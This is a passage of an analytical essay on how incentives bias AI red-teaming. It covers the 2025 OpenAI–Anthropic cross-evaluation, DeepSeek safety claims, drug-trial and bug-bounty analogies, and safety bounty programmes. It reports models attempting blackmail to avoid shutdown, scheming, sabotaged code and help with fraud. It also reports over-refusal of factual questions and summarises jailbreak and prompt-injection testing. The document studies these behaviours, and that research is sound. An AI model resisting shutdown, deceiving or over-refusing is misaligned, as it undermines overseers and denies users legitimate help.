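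| Test | Run by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's instructions conflict with the user's | OpenAI | Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Disguised harmful requests | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini scored above the Claude models |
| Factual questions | OpenAI | Claude models refused up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more errors |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; Opus 4 and o4-mini did worse |
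| Requests for help with drugs, weapons or terrorism | Anthropic | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped much more readily than o3 or the Claude models |
| Going along with a user's delusions | Anthropic | Most frequent in Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 |
| Blackmail to avoid a shutdown | Anthropic | Every model attempted it in some scenarios |
| Refusing when it should have helped | Anthropic | Most frequent in o3, at about 4% of extreme cases |

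Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most of the behaviours it tested. It was more concerned about OpenAI's other three models than about Claude, especially over misuse.

### Did either company favour itself?

Both reports contain conclusions that favored the competitor. Anthropic ranked an OpenAI model above its own flagship. OpenAI found that Claude performed best on conflicting instructions, and explained away much of Claude's weaker score on disguised requests.

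That score came from an automated grader. In one test, a landlord who despised babies and disabled people asked what to tell prospective tenants. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which said it would not advise on discrimination, but failed Opus 4, which listed lawful ways to screen tenants. OpenAI's staff read many such answers and found that grading mistakes affected every model but were more common for Claude. They concluded that most of the gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models came from the grader. A company that only wanted to beat a competitor could have published the raw scores and noted that they came from an established benchmark.

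The results for o4-mini look more suspicious. It scored above Claude in OpenAI's test of resistance to harmful requests, but Anthropic found it far more willing than Claude to help with misuse. On this topic, each company's test made its own models look better. The two tests counted different kinds of failure, so the crossed comparison described earlier can't be used to measure how far each company favoured itself.

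The two companies were counting different things, however. OpenAI took 60 questions that its own policies prohibit and disguised each in about 20 ways, such as translating it or asking how people had done something "in the past". Anthropic's simulated users often made their requests openly, and the most compliant models needed little persuasion when the operator's instructions were permissive. A model could refuse disguised requests and still comply with open ones under a permissive operator, so both results for o4-mini could be accurate. The different tests are enough to explain the disagreement, though they don't rule out bias in how each company chose them.

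Tests built for one company's models can also accidentally disadvantage or favour another's. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score the conversations, which might have helped Claude. It also ran many tests without following OpenAI's advice on how to run its reasoning models, which might have hurt those models. For its tests of conflicting instructions, OpenAI replayed to Claude attacks that human red-teamers had developed against OpenAI's models. Claude's weak points may lie elsewhere, so OpenAI expected it to do well.

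The factual questions show how much the choice of score matters. In this invented example, two models each face 100 questions.

| | Cautious model | Talkative model |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 70 | 10 |
| Right | 15 | 50 |
| Wrong | 15 | 40 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 15% | 40% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | 50% | 44% |

The cautious model's developer could report the first percentage, and its rival could report the second. OpenAI reported both sides of this trade-off, saying that Claude's refusals showed an awareness of uncertainty but limited the model's usefulness.

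Mutual leniency is harder to rule out. Both companies published serious failures, including help with biological weapons, so they did not hide everything. But this frankness carried fairly little risk. OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the reports came out, and it said in its report that the new model was substantially better on sycophancy, factual errors and misuse. It could therefore present much of Anthropic's criticism as a problem it was already fixing.

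Publishing simultaneously did not prevent OpenAI and Anthropic from matching each other's tone. OpenAI's report discusses what it learned from Anthropic's tests, so OpenAI must have seen those results before it published. If Anthropic's findings had been harsh, OpenAI would have had time to make its own report harsher. However, Anthropic publicly released test materials, which makes it easier for outsiders to catch results that are too harsh or too mild.

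TechCrunch reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude shortly after the tests and accused OpenAI of breaking Anthropic's terms of service. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the cutoff was unrelated to the tests. Still, a rival that buys access to a model can lose it, just as an invited evaluator can.

### The second exchange

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had nearly agreed to test each other's models again. They and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year, according to a Chinese summary of the story, Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Each company would have tested only models that the other already sold and promised not to keep the other's data. The talks reached the contract stage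 before the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, according to Ehsan, who relays a podcast's account of the reporting.

Ehsan suggests that a company's lawyers might object because a competitor would learn where the model breaks and could use its answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. The ban on keeping data looks like an attempt to deal with this, though a company would have trouble proving that its competitor had obeyed.

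Liability is another possible obstacle. Elon Musk, whose companies make the Grok models, said that a laboratory would face "enormous" liability if it released a model after a rival had raised a red flag. A victim's lawyers could use the rival's written warning to show that the developer knew of the danger. This would give warnings more force, but it would also give developers a reason to avoid asking for them, or to prefer them spoken rather than written. Ehsan therefore doubts that a voluntary scheme would last, since a company that stays out has no such warnings on file. Limiting the tests to models already on sale would have reduced the problem, because no warning could arrive before the release, but it would also have made the tests less useful for deciding whether to release a model.

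Musk has asked for tests before release. In July 2026 he called for rival laboratories to review each other's most advanced models, with government stepping in only as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). 李's *马斯克提出AI安全新思路* reports that he repeated the idea at a conference in September. He argued that developers should not evaluate their own models, because they stop seeing their own mistakes and may train a model to pass familiar tests. He proposed checking the testing logs for signs of distillation.

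His argument is about what a developer overlooks in its own model, and the 2025 exercise gives it some support. OpenAI said that Anthropic had tried unusual scenarios, such as whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour, that lay outside the areas OpenAI itself prioritised. But a rival that brings new tests still has reasons to exaggerate or keep quiet.

The large developers have meanwhile started cooperating more closely. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been discussing a joint standards body before Amodei's September call for coordination. On 15 September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working with both competitors on safety. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the work had been under way for several weeks and that he saw no need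 for an exemption from competition law, according to Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet*.

Regular contact between rivals makes another round of evaluation more likely, which in the retaliation game increases the reward for leniency. Ehsan warns that dominant laboratories could certify each other, which would make it harder for new companies to enter the market but would not make models much safer. A standards body could reduce this risk by setting the tests and publication rules in advance, because publishing a harsh result would then not be the evaluating company's choice.

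### What Anthropic said about DeepSeek

A developer can also criticise a competitor without any agreement between them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model. Shortly afterwards, Amodei discussed it in an interview, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* (Schneider, 2025).

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said the company had tested whether DeepSeek's model would produce information about biological weapons that people could not easily find on Google or in textbooks. He said the model did "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested", with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". Kowatek's *Anthropic CEO says DeepSeek was ‘the worst’*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, reports that Anthropic routinely runs such tests on various models.

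Amodei did not give a score, the number of questions, the names of the models that did better, or the version of DeepSeek's model, so readers could not repeat the test or tell whether DeepSeek had come last by a wide margin. In the 2025 exercise, by contrast, OpenAI published examples of the questions and answers, including some that its grader had scored wrongly.

Anthropic had more than one reason to publicise the result. In the same interview with Schneider, Amodei called DeepSeek a new competitor and argued for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Anthropic repeated its concern in a March submission to the White House (Anthropic, 2025). According to The Decoder, the submission concentrated on R1's willingness to discuss biological weapons. OpenAI's submission also warned about DeepSeek, but stressed Chinese state control and the theft of intellectual property.

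In June, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told a congressional committee that DeepSeek's systems had the same risks as American ones but lacked their safeguards. Clark (2025) said their main restrictions kept them in line with Communist Party doctrine. Anthropic's private test had by then become a comparison between Chinese and American products. In a written follow-up question to Clark, Representative Haley Stevens described R1 as answering plainly malicious questions with minimal refusal, while American models "like Claude consistently refuse".

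Chinese commentators noticed the conflict of interest. One, translated in ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek*, agreed that safety was important but warned against using it as a shield for "technological hegemony". Another accused Amodei of double standards.

The accusation of self-interest doesn't make the claim false, and other testers did find R1's safeguards weak. At the end of January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful requests on R1, and it blocked none. However, the attacks also worked 96% of the time on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 86% of the time on GPT-4o. These results suggest that R1's safeguards were very poor but some American models were nearly as bad. The test covered many kinds of harm and did not specifically check Amodei's claim about biological weapons. Cisco also sells AI security products, so it had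 its own reason to publicise weak models. FAR.AI, which does not sell a competing model, later found that low-skill attackers could nearly always defeat the safeguards of a newer DeepSeek model (Pelrine, *Security Stress Test*). US government testers have also examined Chinese models.

Amodei also qualified the claim, saying he did not think current models were "literally dangerous in this way", although he expected they might be within a year or so. The remark about blocks concerned the model's willingness to answer, but a willing model is dangerous only if its answers are good enough to help an attacker. Headlines that called DeepSeek "the worst" left out Amodei's qualification. The press can therefore exaggerate a finding after the evaluator has reported it, and the evaluator's company may still benefit.

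Anthropic had little to fear from retaliation by DeepSeek, because it had no testing agreement with the company to lose and did not sell Claude in China. The retaliation game predicts that Anthropic would take a harsher tone towards DeepSeek than towards OpenAI, and it did. DeepSeek's much weaker safeguards could also explain the difference.

An evaluator's claims about competitors are more credible when it puts its own product through the same test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes new failures in leading models acting as autonomous agents, including sabotaged code and help with fraud. The team includes people from Anthropic and the UK's AISI. Its work the year before reported that models from across the industry, including Anthropic's Claude, would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. Claude's inclusion is evidence that Anthropic was not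 only trying to embarrass its competitors.

### How drug companies beat their competitors without false data

Drug companies have compared their products with competitors' for decades. In a head-to-head trial, researchers give one group of patients the sponsor's drug and another group a competing drug. The sponsor usually designs the trial, so a company promoting its own drug also evaluates a rival's.

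Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) collected trials that compared newer antipsychotics, which treat schizophrenia, with one another. Their paper is titled *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. Of the company-sponsored trials, 90% reported an overall result in favour of the sponsor's drug. In trials comparing olanzapine with risperidone, olanzapine came out ahead in all five sponsored by its maker, Eli Lilly, and risperidone came out ahead in three of the four sponsored by its maker, Janssen.

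The companies could get these results without inventing data, for example by adjusting the dose of the competing drug. Risperidone is more likely to cause stiffness and tremors at high doses, so a generous dose makes it look hard to tolerate, while too small a dose makes almost any drug look ineffective. A sponsor can also choose which outcome to emphasise. Olanzapine often causes weight gain, so its maker would benefit from highlighting movement problems and a competitor from highlighting weight. Heres and colleagues also found possible bias in patient selection, statistics and the wording of results. Some companies may also have left unfavourable trials unpublished, which would raise the 90% figure even if every published trial were fair.

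*Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) made a broader comparison and found a smaller effect. It combined 75 papers for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Studies sponsored by a manufacturer reported favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. If 60% of independent studies were favourable on each measure, about 76% of sponsored studies would report favourable results and about 80% would report favourable conclusions. The evidence on side effects was too uncertain to show a difference, which limits how well the review applies to red-teaming, since red-teamers measure harms.

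The sponsored studies did at least as well as the others on the usual quality checks, such as whether patients and doctors knew who was getting which drug, but their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. A reviewer using a standard checklist would probably have missed the bias, because the checklist covers whether researchers carried out a comparison properly, not whether they chose a fair one.

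Each of these choices has a counterpart in red-teaming.

| Choice in a drug trial | Counterpart in a red-team comparison | How a rival could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Dose of the competing drug | Settings and instructions for the competing model | Turn its reasoning off, or use a set-up that suits only the tester's model |
| Which competing drug to test | Which competing model and version to test | Compare its own flagship with a cheap or outdated model |
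| Main outcome | Type of failure and how to score it | Count wrong answers and ignore refusals, or the reverse |
| Which patients to include | Which attacks to try | Use attacks that it has already trained its own model to resist |
| Wording of the conclusion | Headline and summary | Lead with the one category in which the competitor did worst |

The 2025 exercise contains unintentional versions of several of these. Anthropic's set-ups may have disadvantaged OpenAI's reasoning models, much as a badly chosen dose disadvantages a drug. OpenAI drew its questions from areas that its own policies prohibited, which may have favored its models because a company trains its models to follow its own policies. Unlike in many of the drug trials, each company also published a report on the other's products, so readers could see that Claude did better in some comparisons and OpenAI's models in others.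 A doctor who read only Eli Lilly's trials would not have known that Janssen's found the opposite.

### Reviewers who compete for the same reward

A drug company controls the whole trial, but *Peer Review and Competition in the Art Exhibition Game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) studied people whose only power was to give a score. The 144 participants created simple pictures of faces on a computer, submitted them to exhibitions and scored one another's pictures. Those scores decided which pictures an exhibition accepted.

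In some sessions, everyone whose picture was accepted earned a fixed sum. In the competitive sessions, the artists accepted by an exhibition split its reward, so each accepted picture reduced the others' earnings. A reviewer could therefore gain by giving a good picture a low score.

Competition led to more rejections, more unfair reviews and less agreement between reviewers. It also encouraged participants to make more varied pictures. To check the quality of the reviews, the researchers collected 23,627 ratings from people online who had no stake in the game. By these ratings, stricter reviewing did not improve the average quality of accepted pictures, because reviewers also rejected more of the good ones.

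The experiment is the clearest evidence here for exaggeration, because it changed the reward while the task stayed the same. It also shows why severe ratings are a poor sign of rigour. A rival that flags twice as many answers as dangerous may have found more dangerous answers, or it may have lowered its standard. Someone without a stake would need to score a sample of the same answers to tell which happened.

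Reviewers had a lot of freedom, though, because a face has no correct score. Someone evaluating an AI model has less freedom when reporting that it revealed a working password than when rating a conversation as "manipulative". The participants also had much less to lose than companies that expect to deal with each other for years, so we can't learn much from the experiment about whether such companies would be lenient with each other.

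### One deadline for Google and its competitors

Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, follows a disclosure policy that limits Google's discretion when it evaluates rivals' products. Since 2014, the team has looked for serious flaws in widely used software, including products made by Google, Apple and Microsoft. It reports each flaw privately to the maker and normally publishes the details if the flaw isn't fixed within 90 days, though it allows a short extension when a fix is close. Since 2021, it has usually waited 30 days after a timely fix before publishing, so that users can install the fix. The same policy applies to Google's own products.

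*A Walk Through Project Zero Metrics* (Schoen, 2022) covers 376 flaws found between 2019 and 2021. Project Zero had reported 96 of them to Microsoft, 85 to Apple and 60 to Google. The table includes flaws that the companies had fixed or that had passed the deadline.

| Company | Flaws | Average days to fix | Missed the deadline and any extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 56 | 44 | 1 |
| Apple | 84 | 69 | 4 |
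| Microsoft | 80 | 83 | 4 |

These figures show that Google's researchers reported many flaws in Google's own products and recorded at least one missed deadline against it, but not that they searched every company's products equally hard. Google may have had fewer reported flaws because its software was safer, because other Google staff had already found them, or because Project Zero spent less time on it. Google's faster fixes may also reflect better contact between colleagues. In the earlier formula, the deadline mainly protects the last factor, the chance that a reported flaw becomes public. The team still decides what to test and for how long.

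Competitors have also complained about the deadline. In January 2015, Google published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Chris Betz of Microsoft wrote in *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015) that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". Google could answer that it had applied its usual deadline. An exception for Microsoft might have protected users for those two days, but Google could then have asked Microsoft for a favour in return.

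Microsoft later criticised Google in turn. In 2017, its researchers reported a serious flaw in Google's Chrome browser, waited for the fix, and then pointed out that Google had made the code for the fix public before most users received it. Whether or not this was retaliation, it helped Chrome's users, because Google repaired a flaw and heard about a weakness in how it released fixes. Rivals that respond to criticism by testing each other harder produce more findings, but they can also respond by withdrawing access or agreeing to keep quiet, which leads to fewer.

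AI developers could copy Project Zero's disclosure deadline more easily than the rest of the arrangement. Project Zero can study software on its own computers without the maker's permission, but a developer that sells access to a model over the internet can block a rival's account. A software maker can also usually repair a specific error, whereas a fix for one jailbreak may leave similar ones working. A rule for AI would therefore need to define what counts as a fix. Otherwise, the two companies would have to negotiate the definition for each finding, which would bring back the threat of retaliation.

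## Academics and bounty hunters

Project Zero's researchers draw a salary from Google whether or not they find a flaw, but academics and bounty hunters usually gain nothing until they find one. An academic who demonstrates a new kind of failure can publish it and earn credit from other researchers. The developer pays a hunter a bounty for each reported flaw it accepts. Neither reward depends entirely on the developer's goodwill, because it doesn't control what journals publish and it announces a bounty's terms in advance. These rewards influence which flaws academics and hunters look for and whose models they test.

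### What academics can publish

A successful attack is easier to publish than a failed one. The model's answer is enough to show that an attack worked, but when an attack fails, a reviewer can't easily tell whether the model was well defended or the attacker was clumsy. If 20 university teams each try a different attack on the same model and only the three that succeed publish their results, readers never learn of the 17 failures. Every paper may be accurate, but together they make the model look easier to break than it is.

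This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists about 20 papers by outsiders who tested released models, using methods such as rarely spoken languages, persuasion and further training to remove safeguards. All of them found vulnerabilities, but the list was meant to show how useful outside research is, so it would have left out failed attacks anyway.

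It is also plausible, but not established, that academics prefer general methods to faults in single products. An attack that works on five companies' models gives other researchers more to build on than a fault in one chatbot, which may be fixed before reviewers have read the paper. Most of the listed papers do describe types of attack. One product-specific finding that Longpre and colleagues discuss, that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem", came from an artist.

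There is better evidence that academics favour models that are cheap or easy to access. Longpre and colleagues report, from experience rather than a count of papers, that most independent red teaming in early 2024 targeted Meta's Llama models or OpenAI's models. Researchers could download Llama and attack it on their own computers without risking account closure. OpenAI's models were powerful, popular and available through an API, and the company often enforced its rules loosely. These models are now old, but Feffer and colleagues had trouble getting access more recently, when several companies didn't answer their requests to attack closed models.

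A company that lets anyone download its model may have more failures published than a company that restricts access to a model with just as many flaws. This is partly because some researchers can't get access to the restricted model. Incentives bias the findings when an academic could test the restricted model but chooses the open one to publish sooner.

Academics may also avoid testing for the most serious dangers. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers might choose milder attacks over more dangerous ones, or text over images, because they don't know how the company or their colleagues will react. The published record could then overstate how often attacks succeed and contain too little about the worst things a model can do.

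Money from developers, by contrast, encourages leniency. Some companies run research access programmes that include free or subsidised credits for using their models. An academic who needs those credits for the next project has much the same reason to be lenient as an evaluator that needs access. Longpre and colleagues describe a "strong impression" that knowing someone at OpenAI helps an application, and say that researchers without connections may never hear back. Anyone who believed this would hesitate to embarrass the people who might help. It is plausible, but not established, that credits soften published findings. Testing this would require comparing papers with and without developers' support, as Cochrane did for drug trials.

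Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers keep supplying the credits but let universities, or a US government programme that shares computing resources with researchers, decide who receives access. They accept that this would achieve little if a developer worked with only a few partners or left out its critics.

### Suspended accounts and safe harbours

A red-teamer who asks a chatbot for bomb instructions to test whether it refuses usually breaks the same rule as someone who wants to build a bomb. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of this research. A developer can respond by closing the researcher's account or by suing. In the United States, it could try to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a section of copyright law on breaking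 digital locks. When the New York Times sued OpenAI, the company tried to get the lawsuit dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

Account suspensions are the more immediate risk. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research, and most involved Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist who had found the plagiarism problem, without warning or explanation, and the artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the other cases to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't check how common suspensions were or what prompted them. Their informal survey also left out people who avoided such research because of the risk, so it may understate the effect.

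The authors, who do this kind of research and would benefit from protection, asked developers for two promises. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules, for example by keeping a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A technical safe harbour protects their accounts from suspension and lets them appeal if the company suspends one by mistake. Neither would protect a researcher from criminal prosecution, which is a risk because in some places it is a crime to generate certain images for any purpose.

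Safe harbours in 2024 mostly covered conventional security problems, such as breaking into someone else's account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith. After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", but Longpre and colleagues still found its scope ambiguous.

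Anthropic's public bounty policy of May 2026 still offers a legal safe harbour, with the same weakness. The company says it will not sue researchers who, in its "sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow the rules, but it doesn't promise to keep their accounts open. The policy also excludes jailbreaks and harmful answers from the bounty, so someone who tests what Claude will say can't be sure that the safe harbour applies.

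In January, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bounty programmes for others, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. It builds on one that many companies had adopted for ordinary software. Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, reports that the new safe harbour extends to people who study safety and other "unexpected" behaviour. Adoption is voluntary, so it protects researchers only when they test the systems of companies that have signed up.

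New laws may not fill the gap. The security-research site Disclose.io reviewed ten US state bills on advanced AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). The bills regulate developers, and none includes a safe harbour for AI-assisted security research. One Michigan bill would require large developers to plan for a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". To prevent such attacks, a developer might block a legitimate researcher whose requests look like a criminal's.

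### How a bounty's terms change what hunters submit

A developer that offers a bounty sets the scope, the payment, the rules for judging severity and the terms of confidentiality. Scope seems to matter most when hunters choose where to work. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023), 56 hunters listed what influenced them and 159 rated the resulting 54 factors. Hunters rated money and the chance to learn as the main benefits, and scope as the main difference between programmes. Reputation was among the least important motives. A developer that excludes a topic from its bounty can therefore expect most hunters to work on something else.

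A flaw's severity determines the payout, so the hunter has a reason to exaggerate it and the developer has a reason to play it down. The hunters' main complaints were about communication, including slow replies and disputes over grading. In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied 9,942 published reports from HackerOne. Companies had not accepted 1,400 of them (14%). The share among all submitted reports is probably higher, since companies have little reason to publish spam. A rejected report could still describe a real flaw, because the reasons for rejection included being outside the programme's scope, having too little impact, and describing a deliberate design choice.

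Zheng and colleagues also looked for favouritism. They found 259 pairs of very similar reports that had received different outcomes. Among the pairs where the hunters' reputations differed, the one with the higher reputation got the better outcome in 155 (70%) and the worse one in 66. In the remaining pairs, the hunters had equal reputations.

This may not all be favouritism. HackerOne adds seven points to a hunter's reputation for each accepted report, so a high reputation is partly the result of having reports accepted. The companies' circumstances can also differ. In one pair, Palo Alto Software accepted a report from a hunter with 8,342 points, while the Kubernetes project rejected a near-identical one from a hunter with 44, saying that an attacker could not have used the flaw to change anything sensitive on its site.

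HackerOne deducts five points for a report marked "Not Applicable" and ten for spam, which discourages hunters from submitting doubtful findings. Anthropic's policy allows it to close theoretical or false reports written by AI as "Not Applicable". This should reduce the number of plausible but worthless AI-written reports that software maintainers have complained about. It could also keep a newcomer from reporting a real flaw that is hard to demonstrate.

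Developers could have an AI model sort the reports. When Zheng and colleagues tried this with GPT-5, a 2025 model, it accepted about 72% of the invalid reports. After the researchers gave it similar past reports, it caught 86% of the invalid reports about one common type of flaw, up from 29%. However, a model that learns from past decisions could copy any favouritism in them.

Most programmes pay only the first person to report a flaw. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) puts duplicates at 30 to 40% of submissions, and notes that hunters may spend weeks on a flaw that only one of them gets paid for. *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020) notes that the race to report first encourages hurried reports that lack essential details. A second, fuller report might be more useful to the developer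 but earns its author little or nothing.

Hunters also move on quickly. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 programmes on HackerOne. Discoveries usually peaked within weeks of a launch, then declined as a power law with exponent −0.4, which implies about 40% as many in the tenth week as in the first. Later flaws paid more on average, but not enough to make up for being harder to find. In the simplest version of the statistical model, each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme that month.

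When reports of flaws in an AI model become rarer, the model may have become safer, or the hunters may have left for a newer bounty. Maillart and colleagues found that the number of flaws discovered grew slightly faster than the number of hunters, probably because each hunter brings different skills and soon runs out of new ideas.

### What happened when Google tripled its top reward

In July 2024, Google raised the highest reward in its main bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010 but left rewards for the lowest tier unchanged. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months from July. They measured how strongly hunters responded using elasticity, which is the percentage change in flaws found divided by the percentage change in the average payment. An elasticity above 1 means that findings grew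 faster than pay.

| Type of flaw | Per month before | Per month after | Change in flaws | Change in average payment | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated high or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | +55% | +230% | 0.24 |
| Report of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 4.7 | +211% | +157% | 1.34 |

Reports of flaws in the most important systems also rose, by three a month. The elasticity was about 7, but that estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 2 to 32. Total reports rose by about 37%, though the stricter statistical tests did not clearly show that the reward caused the increase. A smaller share of reports came from a middle tier, so some hunters may have left moderately important flaws to pursue more important ones.

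The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but a few of those who joined after the increase were unusually productive. Experienced hunters also found more of the most valuable flaws. Wang and colleagues suggest that professional hunters respond to the size of the reward, while people who stumble on a flaw during ordinary use only need enough money to make writing it up worthwhile.

Most of the researchers work for Google, whose staff also decide how important each flaw is. Something besides the rewards could have changed in July 2024, although two Google programmes that kept their old rewards saw no significant rise. Despite these doubts, the study is the best evidence here that a developer can redirect hunters towards serious flaws by paying more for them.

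### Why a serious flaw can go unsought

Suppose a bug bounty hunter has one month to test a model. The hunter could find five easy flaws worth $500 each, or look for a serious flaw worth $20,000 with a 10% chance of finding it.

Easy flaws: 5 × $500 = $2,500

Serious flaw: 10% × $20,000 = $2,000

Easy flaws pay better on average, so nobody looks for the serious one. The developer receives five accurate reports, and nobody has hidden anything. But the developer can't conclude from those reports that the model has only minor problems.

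Searching for the serious flaw becomes the better choice if its reward rises above $25,000 or the chance of finding it rises above 12.5%. Other bounty terms can also change the choice.

| Case | Expected pay for easy flaws | Expected pay for the serious flaw | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $2,500 | $2,000 | Easy |
| Developer raises the top reward to $30,000 | $2,500 | $3,000 | Serious |
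| Other hunters report 35% of the easy flaws first | $1,625 | $2,000 | Serious |
| Developer accepts only 75% of serious flaws at full price | $2,500 | $1,500 | Easy |

These calculations assume that the hunter cares only about average pay. A hunter who has to pay rent may still prefer the easy flaws at $30,000, because a month spent looking for the serious flaw has a nine in ten chance of earning nothing. The developer could instead pay someone a salary to look for the serious flaw, or reward partial progress.

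### What AI developers pay for

When OpenAI opened its first bug bounty in 2023, it excluded model safety, saying that safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs", according to TechTarget. In August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company yet had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers.

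In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026) with a top reward of $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI also runs a private programme for biological dangers. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a forum post from around June 2026, describes Anthropic's and Google's programmes.

| Programme in 2026 | What earns a reward | Top reward | Who can take part |
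|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of company secrets, evasion of account controls | $7,500 | Anyone may apply |
| OpenAI, biology | A universal jailbreak that defeats a set of biosafety questions | $50,000 | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, biology | A new jailbreak that gets answers to a set of harmful biological questions | $35,000 | Accepted or invited applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement |
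| Google, AI products | Harmful actions by an AI, leaks of users' data, theft of a model | $20,000 | The public |

OpenAI's and Google's safety programmes and Anthropic's public security bounty all exclude ordinary jailbreaks. The private programmes pay far more for jailbreaks but require secrecy, so the public is least likely to hear about the flaws developers pay most for. Some of this secrecy is justified because a published jailbreak could help someone make a weapon. But a non-disclosure agreement could stop a hunter from saying how close an attack came to succeeding or how the developer responded.

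In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that DeepSeek had no such bounty and that Meta's covered only privacy and security problems, such as extracting a model's training data.

In its public policy, Anthropic supports hunters' right to disclose flaws but tells them not to inform anyone else until they have its written confirmation. Unlike Project Zero's policy, which has a 90-day deadline, Anthropic's policy itself sets no deadline for that confirmation, although it also refers hunters to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines.

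Detailed bounty rules can exclude important flaws. OpenAI's safety programme covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as a web page, but only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. This threshold saves staff from investigating results that nobody can reproduce. But if 1,000 agents read a page containing an attack that works 10% of the time, it would still hijack about 100 of them, and a hunter who found it could not count on being paid.

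Few people have earned a reward from that programme. DIGIT counted two rewards in the programme's first days, averaging $500. The forum post later counted six, with a recent average of $250, the minimum. By comparison, DIGIT counted 417 rewarded flaws in OpenAI's older security bounty. The post's author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but also suggests that few people know about the programme or that OpenAI interprets its rules narrowly to save money. OpenAI doesn't publish the reports it rejects, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

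The biological bounties are closer to all-or-nothing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to get past one product's safeguards on all five questions with a single prompt. OpenAI could choose to pay smaller amounts for partial success, but a hunter who succeeded on four of the five questions was guaranteed nothing. Once somebody had won, the others had much less reason to continue. In July, OpenAI doubled the reward and made the programme permanent. Google's experience suggests that a larger reward should attract more skilled hunters, if OpenAI accepts their applications.

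Anthropic's earlier bounties show how hard it is to interpret a failure to find anything. To test a new defence, Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying, or about 16 hours each, and none succeeded. In February 2025, Anthropic ran a public demonstration of the defence for a week. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part and four teams shared $55,000.

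The larger crowd may not explain the different result, even though Maillart and colleagues found that more hunters find more flaws. Anthropic tested a prototype in the first bounty, so the two groups may not have attacked the same defence. It also counted only complete success in that bounty, whereas the later winners included people with "near-universal" jailbreaks. The earlier result shows only that nobody met a demanding target in those 3,000 hours, and some participants may still have got dangerous answers.

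### Reporting a flaw to several companies

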